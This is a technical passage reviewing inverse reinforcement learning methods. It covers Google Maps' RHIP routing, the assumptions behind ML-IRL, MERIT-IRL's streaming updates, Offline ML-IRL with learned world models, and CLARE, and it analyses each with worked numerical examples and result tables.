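Each sweep multiplies z by the same matrix. Barnes and colleagues identify this as power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's dominant eigenvector. The destination contributes an eigenvalue of 1. Sweeps converge if all loops elsewhere in the graph produce eigenvalues below 1. Free waiting violates this condition because it adds a second eigenvalue of exactly 1.

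The usual starting point sets z to 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere. Information spreads by one segment per sweep, so reaching every origin takes at least as many sweeps as there are segments on the shortest route from the farthest origin. Barnes and colleagues instead start from the value of the single best route from each segment, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. This starting point is closer to the solution, which sums over all routes. They also tried solving the equation with Arnoldi iteration and with a closed-form matrix series, and report both as negative results.

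"Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps" fits the problem into memory by dividing the world into regions and training a separate reward model for each. It also merges any road segment that has only one exit into the next segment. Merging adds the segments' features together, which is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a neural network.

Their own algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), uses a soft policy only for the first H steps and then follows the best route to the destination. They compared it with three existing methods that correspond to particular values of H. The table gives the percentage of test trips in selected metropolitan areas for which the predicted route exactly matched the driver's, using the best-performing type of reward for each method.

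| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest travel time | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| Travel time plus hand-designed penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Best route only (H = 0) | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| One soft step (H = 1) | 49.9 | 55.5 |
| Soft throughout (maximum entropy) | 50.1 | 54.9 |
| RHIP | 50.3 | 55.6 |

One soft step gives nearly all the benefit of a soft policy. The remaining differences between the soft methods are small, and Barnes and colleagues used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.122. The form of the reward mattered more. With the maximum-entropy method, replacing a linear reward with the best alternative raised the figure for cars from 45.2 to 50.1 per cent.

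Worldwide, RHIP matched 49.6 per cent of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for travel time plus penalties. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops from the data, although the soft model gives such trips some probability. The test therefore leaves out the behaviour for which the undiscounted model is least reliable.

The finished system computes the reward of each segment once, stores it, and answers each request with an ordinary search for the highest-reward route, which is also the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model. It therefore doesn't need the soft policy. One table of rewards works for all 200 million destinations, whereas policies would need a separate table for each. The approach depends on the road graph being sparse, with typically fewer than 10 exits per segment, and on turns having deterministic outcomes. The binned robot has 5,000 times as many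 states, its state graph isn't sparse, and its actions don't have deterministic outcomes.

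## The assumption of independent, identically distributed demonstrations

The convergence theorem for ML-IRL also depends on how demonstrations reach the algorithm. Liu and Zhu describe its input as i.i.d. samples from a dataset collected beforehand. "I.i.d." can stand for three conditions here:

- Independent trajectories: what happens in one recording gives no information about what happens in another.
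- One policy: the same unchanging policy produced every recorded action.
- Fresh draws: at each reward update, the algorithm picks a trajectory at random from the collected set, whatever it picked before.

### What the likelihood needs and what the proof needs

The likelihood assumes that a single policy generated all the demonstrations. The probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its events, each conditional on the events before it. If each action depends on the past only through the current state, its factor is π_θ(a | s). The factors for starting states and transitions do not contain θ. Dependence between the steps of a trajectory therefore does not invalidate the likelihood, nor does dependence between trajectories through their states. For example, two taxi drivers in the same traffic jam face related situations, but the formula still holds if each chooses according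 to the situation. It fails if one driver follows the other, unless the state includes the car in front.

The convergence proof requires fresh draws because the sampled update must equal the right gradient on average, apart from the policy's lag. In the theoretical version of ML-IRL, Zeng and colleagues sample a new trajectory from the demonstrator's policy in every round, but in the version they run, they sample from a stored dataset. Those draws are random, so they are independent even if the stored trajectories are not. Without random draws, the order of the data would matter. For example, a program that worked through a thousand recordings of one person and then a thousand of another would drift towards the first person's reward and then towards the second's.

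The proof still holds when the demonstrations come from more than one person. For any mixture of demonstrators, there is a single policy with the same average occupancy, and the theorem applies to that policy as if one demonstrator had followed it. The algorithm therefore still converges, but the reward it finds may not describe any of the actual demonstrators.

### Two groups fitted as one

Suppose that in the wait-or-go example, with γ = 0.9, half the demonstrators go with probability 0.5 at each step and the other half with probability 0.95. Fitting the groups separately gives θ ≈ 6.24 for the slow group and θ ≈ 29.9 for the fast group. Their discounted counts of going are 0.909 and 0.995, which average 0.952. A single policy produces that average if it goes with probability 0.664, and the reward that explains it is θ ≈ 10.5.

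This is well below 18.1, the average of the two rewards. The slow group's episodes last longer, so they supply 63 per cent of the discounted decisions. The reward needed also rises steeply as the probability of going approaches 1, so a reward much lower than the average produces a policy between those of the two groups.

The error matters once circumstances change. Suppose the agent gets a second way to end the episode, with a reward of 12. If its reward for going is θ, the agent chooses the new exit over the old one with odds of exp(12 − θ) to 1.

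| | Goes at each step | θ | Episodes ending by the new exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow group | 0.50 | 6.24 | 99.7% |
| Fast group | 0.95 | 29.9 | 0% |
| Both groups together | – | – | 50% |
| Pooled fit | 0.664 | 10.5 | 82% |

The problem shows up in the timing of the decisions but not in the usual check on the fit, since the pooled model matches the average discounted count exactly and the gradient is zero. A single policy in this example must give the same percentage of waiting agents going at every step. In the mixed data, 72.5 per cent of agents go at the first step, 54 per cent of those who waited once go at the second, and 50 per cent of those who waited twice go at the third. The percentage falls because the agents still waiting are mostly slow ones. Rust's undiscounted likelihood also gives a different estimate on the same data, θ ≈ 10.2, whereas the two likelihoods agree when one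 policy produced all the data.

Falling percentages could also come from identical people who all lose interest in going as they wait. If the analyst recorded each person only once, the data would be exactly the same under both explanations, so the analyst needs several episodes from each person to tell them apart.

Independence between trajectories also matters when the same people are recorded repeatedly, because it affects how precise the fit is. If ten people, drawn at random from the two groups, contribute ten episodes each, the 100 episodes determine the average discounted count about as precisely as 35 episodes from 35 different people. Standard errors that treat all 100 as independent would be too small by a factor of about 1.7.

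### Methods for mixed and changing demonstrators

The usual remedy is to fit a separate reward for each group of demonstrators and infer which group produced each trajectory. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between these two tasks. It uses the current estimate of each group's reward to compute the probability that each trajectory came from each group, then refits each group's reward with every trajectory weighted by that probability. Each refit is a full IRL problem, so the computation grows with the number of groups.

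With the correct rewards in the example, a trajectory that goes at once has a 66 per cent chance of coming from the fast group. The chance is 16 per cent for "wait, go" and 2 per cent for "wait, wait, go". A single short episode is therefore weak evidence of who produced it, although a large number of them can still determine the two rewards. Knowing which recordings share a demonstrator helps far more. If one person goes at once ten times in a row, the odds in favour of the fast group are 613 to 1. These calculations have to use the ordinary action probabilities, because the discounted likelihood is not a probability.

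The analyst must also decide how many groups there are. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) fits a maximum-entropy reward to each cluster of behaviour without fixing the number of clusters. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does the same with neural-network rewards. It builds on the Dirichlet process, a statistical model that always leaves some probability for a group not seen before. When the number of groups isn't fixed, the number of possible groupings grows so quickly that the exact membership probabilities soon become impractical to compute.

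*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) applies EM to the decisions of students who choose how to work through each problem in a probability tutor. The method, EM-EDM, groups students by inferred reward and learns a policy for each group. With 53 demonstrations, it predicted students' decisions better than methods that assume a single reward, and better than two policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. A second method, THEMES, divides each trajectory into segments so that the reward can change between them. It outperformed the comparison methods on one educational and three clinical datasets. These results favour dropping the one-policy assumption when predicting people's decisions. They are weaker evidence that the inferred rewards are correct, because a model with several policies can fit actions better even if it groups people wrongly.

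Demonstrators can also share a goal but differ in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends existing IRL algorithms to this case. In the wait-or-go example, skill and goals are impossible to separate, because the slow group behaves exactly like people with the fast group's reward of 29.9 and an entropy weight of 4.8 instead of 1. With several features, the two can be distinguished, because lower skill shrinks all the fitted weights in the same proportion, while a different goal changes their ratios. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also uses several imperfect demonstrators, but works with the whole set of rewards consistent with their behaviour instead of choosing one.

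Islam found that adding lower-quality demonstrations made the learned policy worse when they were unranked and better when they were ranked.

An older approach uses trajectories of unknown origin only as a guide to which rewards are plausible. In *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (first published in 2015, reposted in 2026), Audiffren, Valko and colleagues fit the likelihood to a few expert trajectories. From this likelihood they subtract a penalty whenever the reward gives very different totals to two similar trajectories, including unlabelled ones that may come from people with other goals. The method improved on plain MaxEnt-IRL in a highway-driving task and two grid worlds.

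The penalty's benefit depends on the similarity measure and on whether the unlabelled set includes good behaviour. With one feature, as in the wait-or-go example, the penalty is a constant times θ², so it only pulls the reward towards zero. The update rule that Audiffren and colleagues print mistakenly adds the penalty itself, a single number, where gradient ascent would subtract the penalty's vector of derivatives.

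### Learning from an unfinished trajectory

Data can also arrive while the fit is running. If complete trajectories arrive from the same demonstrator, each is an independent draw, so the usual reasoning still applies. An unfinished trajectory is harder to handle because each new observation starts where the last one ended and therefore depends on it.

One existing approach is to learn a reward for each possible goal beforehand and use Bayes' rule to decide which goal best explains the movements so far. It works only if the true goal is on the list. MERIT-IRL, the algorithm of Liu and Zhu, instead updates the reward itself after every step. When it observes the pair (sₜ, aₜ), it adds this loss to the total:

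−γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + (λγᵗ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first part of the loss is the discounted negative log-likelihood of the new action. The second part penalises distance from θ̄, a prior guess at the reward parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm then improves the policy once and the reward once, as ML-IRL does, so that it can finish before the next observation.

The reward update has to account for a future that nobody has seen yet. For a complete trajectory, the soft values cancel in pairs. For a trajectory that has reached time t, one value is left over at the end:

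Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ; θ) + γᵗ⁺¹ V_θ(sₜ₊₁) − V_θ(s₀).

This is exact when outcomes are certain and holds on average when they are random. The gradient of the leftover value is the discounted sum of ∇r that the soft-optimal policy would accumulate from that point on. MERIT-IRL estimates this gradient by running the learned policy from the demonstrator's current state. It appends the result to the observed steps and compares the completed trajectory with one that the learned policy produces from the starting state.

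A simpler method would compare only the observed steps with an equally long piece of the learner's trajectory. In the wait-or-go example at θ = 0, the soft-optimal policy goes with probability 0.165 and has a discounted count of 0.664. If the demonstrator has waited once, the completed trajectory has an expected count of 0.9 × 0.664 = 0.598, so the average update is 0.598 − 0.664 = −0.066. This is the exact gradient for one recorded wait. The simpler method compares only the first step and gives 0 − 0.165 = −0.165, which is 2.5 times as large because it ignores the demonstrator's chance to go later.

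If the model is right, both updates at the correct reward average to zero over many demonstrations. But MERIT-IRL has only one trajectory, so the simpler method's extra error can't average out.

### A prior from related tasks

Many rewards can fit a single incomplete trajectory, which is why Liu and Zhu add the penalty. They learn θ̄ from related tasks that have the same states, actions and transition probabilities but different rewards. For each task, they use the penalty to fit a reward to one trajectory, then test that reward on the task's other trajectories. They adjust θ̄ until the fitted rewards do well in these tests.

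Further observation never outweighs this prior. In most Bayesian methods, the data eventually outweigh the prior because each observation adds the same amount of evidence. Here the likelihood and penalty terms both shrink as γᵗ, so their balance stays roughly the same however long the trajectory runs. If a demonstrator goes with probability 0.8, the correct reward is 15.87 and the prior is 10, then maximising the average penalised likelihood gives θ ≈ 11.7 even with λ = 0.001, because the likelihood is so flat.

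The theory for learning θ̄ would require a much stronger penalty, because its proof needs the penalty to outweigh any possible non-concavity in the likelihood. With γ = 0.9 and ‖∇r‖ at most 1, the worst-case curvature bounds from the previous section require λ above 4,000. A reward fitted with that penalty can lie at most 0.0005 from the prior, so the trajectory could barely change it. A useful λ has to be far smaller, so the guarantee for a nonlinear reward does not apply.

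### What the regret bounds mean

Because the objective changes at every step, Liu and Zhu measure progress by local regret. At time t, they average the gradients of all the losses so far at the current θₜ and square the length of the result. Total local regret is the sum of these squares over T steps. If it grows more slowly than T, the average gradient at a typical step shrinks towards zero.

The proof deals with dependent observations in three steps:

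1. It bounds the difference between the expected squared gradient under the actual distribution at time t and under a fixed "stationary" distribution.
2. It pretends that the observations are independent draws from the stationary distribution, and bounds the local regret in that easier problem.
3. It adds the two bounds to cover the actual, dependent observations.

The total local regret is then at most of order √T log T. For a linear reward, a stronger result limits ordinary regret (the accumulated loss minus that of the best fixed θ) to order log T.

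The "stationary" distribution in step 1 is the discounted occupancy, which the distribution at time t almost never approaches, as the previous section explained. Step 1 still holds, because the squared gradient of the loss at time t is at most a constant times γ²ᵗ, and its averages under any two distributions therefore differ by at most that amount. The discount makes late observations unimportant, so step 1 doesn't require mixing.

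The same discount makes the theorem nearly trivial, because total local regret stays below a constant even if the algorithm never updates the reward. The gradients shrink as γⁱ, so their sum stays below a fixed limit however many there are. Local regret divides that sum by t + 1 and squares the result, and the total of 1/(t + 1)² over all t is finite. In the wait-or-go example, if the demonstrator goes at once and the learner stays at θ = θ̄ = 0 forever, total local regret never exceeds 0.19. Ordinary regret also stays below a constant for any learner that stays within a fixed distance of the prior.

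Dividing by the total discount weight, Σγⁱ, instead of by t + 1 would give a stricter measure, under which the regret of the learner that never updates its parameters would grow in proportion to T. The published theorem does not establish a bound under this measure, so the case for MERIT-IRL rests on its gradient formula and its experiments.

### The experiments

Liu and Zhu tested the method on three simulated robots that had to keep to a target speed. The reward at each step was minus the difference between the robot's speed and the target. They learned the prior from 50 tasks with targets between 0 and 3, then tested on ten tasks with targets between 1.5 and 2.0. In each test, the method received one demonstrated trajectory of 1,000 steps, one step at a time.

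A fourth task used 2021 prices for 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. Simulated investors differed in how turbulent a stock had to be before they disliked buying it, and the algorithm's data came from one investor over 252 trading days. The table gives average total rewards after the whole trajectory.

| Task | MERIT-IRL | Without the prior | Comparing prefixes only | Prefixes only, no prior | Full trajectory from the start | Demonstrator |
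|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −215 | −387 | −548 | −765 | −209 | −182 |
| Walker | −655 | −892 | −962 | −1,349 | −648 | −634 |
| Hopper | −477 | −670 | −691 | −1,112 | −456 | −422 |
| Stock trading | 387 | 257 | 192 | 72 | 390 | 403 |

On HalfCheetah, a score of −215 means the robot's speed was off by an average of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the demonstrator and 0.55 for the method that compares prefixes. MERIT-IRL nearly matches a version of ML-IRL that has the same prior and sees the full trajectory from the start, and the differences between them are smaller than the spread across test tasks. Removing the completed future hurts performance more than removing the prior on every task, though only slightly more on Hopper.

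MERIT-IRL came close to the demonstrator's performance after 400 steps on HalfCheetah, 500 on Hopper and 600 on Walker, and after 140 trading days on a trading task. In a simulation of a gunman moving through a building, the policy it learned reached the gunman's destination every time once the algorithm had received 80 of the 140 steps.

"After 40 per cent of the trajectory" is less impressive than it sounds, because if the discount factor was 0.99, a common choice for these robots, the first 400 steps carry 98 per cent of the total weight in the objective. The algorithm also makes one update per observation. The version without the prior needed about 900 steps on HalfCheetah, and some of that delay may reflect a need for more updates rather than more data.

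The failure of the prefix method is harder to explain. The future it leaves out has a weight of γᵗ⁺¹, which at a discount factor of 0.99 falls below 1 per cent after about 460 steps. From then on, its updates should be almost the same as MERIT-IRL's, yet it was still far behind after 1,000 steps. Either the discount factor was closer to 1 or the method did not recover from its early errors, perhaps because the step size shrinks over time.

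The tests also favour the prior, since every target speed lay well within the range of the related tasks. A demonstrator whose reward is far from the prior would be a harder case, and often matters most. All the competing methods were variants of MERIT-IRL or ML-IRL, so the table shows which parts of the method help but not how it compares with other approaches.

### A second-order method for streaming data

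*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) also updates the reward after each new observation, mainly to infer an adversary's goals. It starts from the 2008 path formula without transition probabilities, which is exact only when outcomes are certain. The loss contains the logarithm of the formula's normalising constant Z, which is a sum over whole paths, so the loss does not split into one term per observation. The paper replaces it with an upper bound that does split, equal to the cost of the demonstrator's behaviour minus the cost of the learner's, plus a constant.

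The bound can be loose when costs vary widely between paths. With the learner's sampled paths held fixed, the bound's gradient is the same difference between demonstrator and learner that ML-IRL uses. It points in the right direction if the learner's policy is close to soft-optimal. The difference of costs alone has no minimum for a linear reward, so a penalty keeps the parameters from growing without limit.

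Ghanem and colleagues then take Newton-like steps, as the extended Kalman filter does when it tracks a moving object from noisy measurements. The algorithm keeps a matrix that summarises the curvature from earlier observations, so it can learn more from each observation without storing the trajectory. This helps where the likelihood is flat and MERIT-IRL's plain gradient steps are slow. The drawback is that the matrix has one row and one column per reward parameter, which means 25 million entries for a network with 5,000 parameters.

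The paper reports that its method converges faster than several leading IRL methods on simulated benchmarks. It also describes the method as the first to combine step-by-step learning with neural-network rewards, but MERIT-IRL had already done so in 2024.

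## Learning from a fixed dataset with an estimated world model

ML-IRL has to run its policy in an environment or an accurate simulator. When neither is available, the learner has to estimate a world model, P̂, which gives the transition probabilities, from recorded transitions. The lower level then plans in P̂, and the upper level compares real demonstrations with simulated behaviour.

Small errors in the model add up over a simulated trajectory. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, 63 per cent of trajectories go wrong within 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, half of the discounted time, on average, comes after the first mistake. Planning makes this worse because maximising estimated value favours actions whose results the model overrates. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that optimising a policy directly in a learned model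 often harms the policy's performance substantially.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a bad model leads to a bad policy, and in IRL it also leads to a wrong reward. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a delivery van can drive through a ditch. The simulated van takes this shortcut and the demonstrator never did, so the upper level lowers the reward for ditches until the simulated van goes around. The fitted reward then penalizes ditches, even though the demonstrator may not dislike them.

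The wait-or-go example shows how large the effect can be. The demonstrator goes with probability 0.8, γ is 0.9, and the correct reward is 15.87. Suppose some recordings stopped while the agent was still waiting, and the analyst mistook these cutoffs for real endings. The estimated model therefore predicts that 5 per cent of waits end the episode with no reward. Because waiting is riskier in this model, a reward of only 10.88 makes the simulated agent go 80 per cent of the time. That reward fits the actions perfectly, but with the true transition probabilities it predicts that the agent goes only 68 per cent of the time.

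### Offline ML-IRL

Zeng, Li and colleagues extended ML-IRL to fixed datasets in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* and called the method Offline ML-IRL. It uses one dataset of demonstrations and another of transitions. The demonstrations come only from the demonstrator, but the transitions can come from anyone, because the environment responds to an action the same way whoever takes it.

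The first stage fits P̂ to the transitions and constructs a penalty U(s, a), which is zero or negative and is largest in size where the model is least certain. The second stage solves

maximise L(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)] over θ, averaged over the demonstrator's real trajectories,

subject to π_θ maximising E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + U(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)))] in the world model P̂.

The penalty is standard in offline reinforcement learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that a learner that can explore should overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, because trying them produces useful data. A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect that data, so overestimating only leads it to choose actions it knows little about. It does better to lower its estimates by an amount that grows with its uncertainty.

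For robots, the world model is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same transitions. Each network predicts a bell-shaped distribution over next states. One version of the penalty is the largest spread any network predicts. This also penalises actions whose results are random, even when the data describe that randomness well.

The algorithm is otherwise the single loop of ML-IRL. Kang compares it to Hotz and Miller's 1993 estimator from economics, which also starts by estimating the transition probabilities. Kang thinks that the penalty is the only substantive addition, and that the method keeps the older estimator's main weakness because transition probabilities are still hard to estimate when states have many dimensions.

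### Splitting the likelihood

With known transition probabilities, the soft values cancel along the demonstrator's trajectories and leave a simple gradient. With a world model they no longer cancel exactly, because the policy expects next states from P̂ while the recorded ones come from P. Writing log π = Q − V and then adding and subtracting the true average gives

log π_θ(a | s) = r(s, a; θ) + U(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_θ(s′) − V_θ(s) + γ Σ_s′ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V_θ(s′).

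Summed along the demonstrator's trajectories with weights γᵗ, the two middle terms cancel in pairs as before. The result is L(θ) = L̂(θ) + error, where

L̂(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + U(sₜ, aₜ))] − E[V_θ(s₀)]

error = γ/(1 − γ) × the average of Σ_s′ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V_θ(s′) over the demonstrator's occupancy.

Offline ML-IRL maximises the surrogate L̂ and ignores the error term. The gradient of L̂ is the usual difference between the discounted total of ∇r in the demonstrations and the total in policy runs in the world model. For a linear reward, L̂ is concave because V_θ(s₀) is still a maximum of linear functions of θ. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* proves that every stationary point of L̂ is a global maximum in this case, but describes the problem as non-concave. The true likelihood L may not be concave, because the error term can curve upward or downward.

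L and L̂ can be highest at different values of θ. In the example with the false endings, L is highest at θ = 10.88 and L̂ at θ = 13.06, where the simulated agent goes 85 per cent of the time. The surrogate's estimate is closer to the correct reward of 15.87 in this case, but its policy fits the recorded actions less well.

The error term is an average over the demonstrator's occupancy, so a mistake about a state-action pair that the demonstrator rarely visits adds little to the difference between the two objectives. The paper therefore concludes that the transitions need to cover only what the demonstrator visits. But the result limits the error in the likelihood, not in the reward, because both objectives use the same policy π_θ, which the algorithm computed in a model that may be wrong.

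Suppose the wait-or-go agent has a third action, leaving, which ends the episode. The demonstrator takes it once in a thousand steps. With the true transition probabilities, the fitted reward for leaving is 9.2. If the model wrongly predicts that leaving keeps the agent where it is, the fitted reward is about −5.3. The simulated agent can still match the demonstrator's actions almost exactly, but predictions from this reward would be badly wrong in a new situation where leaving mattered.

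### How many transitions the guarantee requires

The paper's main statistical theorem covers finite problems. Let Ω be the set of state-action pairs the demonstrator visits and S_E the set of states it visits. If the transitions are spread evenly over Ω, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reward that maximises L̂ has a likelihood L within ε of the best possible, provided the number of transitions is at least

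4γ² C² c² |Ω| |S_E| ln(|Ω|/δ) / ((1 − γ)² ε²).

C is a limit on the size of the soft values, and c is a number slightly above 1. The number of visited states appears because every visited pair leads to a visited state, and estimating the probabilities of the next states takes more samples when there are more of them.

C contains another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the requirement grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴. The table assumes four actions, 95 per cent confidence, and rewards and penalties of at most 1 in absolute value. At γ = 0.9, an ε of 1 means an average loss of about 0.1 in log-probability per discounted decision.

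| Visited states | γ | ε | Transitions required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ |

The largest robot datasets in the experiments have only about two million transitions, so the theorem explains how the difficulty scales but not why the method works on them. The bound is loose partly because it uses the size of the soft values, although only their variation between possible next states matters. It also allows every state-action pair to lead to any of the visited states. If each pair led to at most five, the first figure would fall by a factor of 20.

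The table counts all four actions in every visited state because a soft-optimal demonstrator takes each with nonzero probability, as Kang also notes. "Covering what the demonstrator visits" therefore means covering every action in every state the demonstrator can reach, even actions it takes once in a million steps. The theorem assumes that the average over demonstrations is exact, so it gives no bound on how many demonstrations the method needs.

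Kang describes the guarantee as a bound on the squared error of the reward, but the theorem bounds only the likelihood. The "best possible" likelihood is the best any reward can achieve in the penalised world model. The paper concludes that the fitted policy is close to the demonstrator's if some reward explains the demonstrator perfectly. But that reward must do so in the penalised model, while the demonstrator acted in the real world without the penalty.

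### What the penalty does to the reward

The lower level uses only the sum r + U, so the upper level can offset any penalty by raising the reward. If the reward is a table with one free entry per state-action pair, the offset is exact. The fitted reward for each pair rises by the size of its penalty, so the best sum r + U stays the same and the fitted policy is no more cautious than it would be without the penalty.

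In the example with the third action, a penalty of 5 on leaving raises the fitted reward for leaving from −5.3 to −0.3. The fitted reward rises with the penalty and is correct only when the penalty is 14.5, the amount by which the model overestimates the discounted value of the next state. An analyst who could calculate that penalty could correct the model instead.

A reward with few parameters cannot offset the penalty, so the penalty distorts the fitted parameters. In the original two-action example, with an accurate model and the reward for waiting fixed at 0, a penalty of 0.5 on waiting lowers the fitted reward for going by 5, from 15.87 to 10.87. Each unit of penalty lowers it by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

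A neural-network reward lies between these cases. The penalty keeps the simulated agent out of unfamiliar regions, so the upper level gets little information there, and the network's output depends on its starting weights and on what it learned elsewhere. This may be better than wrongly assigning those regions a very low reward, but the data still do little to determine the reward there.

Other work on offline reinforcement learning treats uncertainty differently. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) links uncertainty penalties to "soft robust" decision processes, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities but is penalized for implausible choices. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* treats the world model as a random variable instead of relying on a single estimate. Both papers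 assume the reward is known. In IRL, either approach would change how the simulated agent acts, and therefore the fitted reward.

### Results on simulated robots

Zeng, Li and colleagues tested Offline ML-IRL on three MuJoCo robots with transitions from D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data. The "medium" datasets hold one million transitions from a half-trained policy. The "replay" datasets hold all the transitions a learner collected before reaching a set level of performance, and the "medium-expert" datasets add a million transitions from an expert policy to the medium data. The method also received five demonstration trajectories, totaling 5,000 steps. Scores are averages over six random seeds.

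| Robot | Transition data | Offline ML-IRL | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | replay | 3,046 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Half-Cheetah | medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Half-Cheetah | replay | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 | 12,175 |
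| Half-Cheetah | medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker | medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker | replay | 3,995 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 292 | 5,384 |
| Walker | medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 959 | 5,384 |

ValueDICE imitates the demonstrator by matching its occupancy. Like behaviour cloning, it used only the demonstrations, so its scores do not depend on the transition data. Offline ML-IRL led clearly on Half-Cheetah and Walker, but part of its lead over ValueDICE and behaviour cloning may come from the additional transition data it used.

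How well the dataset covered the demonstrator's states mattered more than the number of demonstrations. On Half-Cheetah with medium data, Offline ML-IRL scored 7,690 with one demonstrated trajectory, 7,641 with five and 7,706 with ten. Switching to the medium-expert data raised the five-trajectory score to 11,231. This fits the theory, since the medium data contain few of the states a fast-running demonstrator visits.

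On Hopper with medium data, Offline ML-IRL did worse than even behaviour cloning. Ten demonstration trajectories raised the cloned policy's score to 3,237 but left Offline ML-IRL at 2,461. When demonstrations are plentiful and the world model is poor, planning in the model can produce a worse policy than imitating the demonstrations directly.

The team also tested whether the reward could be reused. They fitted it with the medium-expert data, used it to label the replay transitions, and trained a new policy on the labelled transitions by offline reinforcement learning. The new policy performed about as well as one learned by running Offline ML-IRL directly on the replay data. This was an easier test than the transfer from Custom-Ant to Disabled-Ant because the robot and its dynamics stayed the same.

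### CLARE and the use of lower-quality data

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds caution about model error into the reward itself. Its reward update raises the reward on the demonstrator's data and lowers it on simulated data, as in maximum-entropy IRL. It also weights each recorded state-action pair by β(s, a), which depends on how accurate the world model is there. The policy is then trained to match a mixture of the demonstrator's data and the whole dataset.

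CLARE chooses the weights using a bound on how much less reward the learned policy earns than the demonstrator. One term in the bound is the model's error averaged over the states and actions the learner visits in simulation, multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ). In Offline ML-IRL's bound, the average is over the states and actions the demonstrator visits. The averages differ because CLARE's bound concerns performance in the real world, which depends on where the learner goes, while Offline ML-IRL's concerns only the likelihood of the recorded actions.

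The practical version splits the data by whether the model's uncertainty exceeds a chosen limit. It drops the demonstrator's uncertain steps from the target and spreads their weight evenly over all the data below the limit. If 60 per cent of the demonstrator's steps are uncertain, the target is 40 per cent demonstrator data and 60 per cent general data, which may be mostly low quality.

This probably explains why CLARE's results differ so much between papers. Yue and colleagues report that CLARE scored 4,889 on Half-Cheetah with 5,000 steps from the demonstrator and 5,000 from a half-trained policy, compared with 2,958 for IQ-Learn and 2,375 for behaviour cloning. In the other team's test, CLARE scored 841 with 5,000 demonstrated steps and a million medium-quality transitions. With that mixture, any weight that CLARE takes from the demonstrator goes almost entirely to medium-quality behaviour.

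Yue and colleagues also tried placing an existing offline reinforcement-learning method inside maximum-entropy IRL without CLARE's weights. This combination scored between −33 and 28 on all four robots with the same half-and-half data. Offline ML-IRL has much the same structure and performs far better, but it learned its world model from far more data. Each of its medium datasets had a million transitions, compared with 10,000 in Yue and colleagues' test.

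High scores do not show that a learned reward is accurate. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared learned rewards with true ones on six tasks, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robotic hand. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rewards rise and fall exactly in line with each other.

| Method | Average correlation with the true reward | Average correlation of rankings |
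|---|---|---|
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| CLARE | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| ML-IRL, with environment access | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Their own method, which does not plan in a model | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Offline ML-IRL came last of the nine methods on both measures, though it trained 2.4 to 4.5 times faster than ML-IRL. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, its reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because two rewards can imply the same behaviour and still correlate poorly. But the same problem affects ML-IRL, so the gap between the two versions suggests that losing access to the environment makes the reward less accurate.

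### BiCQL-ML and its claim of a unique answer

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, avoids the world model altogether. The lower level learns a Q-function from recorded transitions by conservative Q-learning. This method minimises the mismatch in the soft Bellman equation plus a penalty, which for a recorded action a in state s is

α [log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].

The penalty lowers the Q-values of actions absent from the data. It also equals α times the negative log-probability of the recorded action, so the lower level already fits the recorded behaviour.

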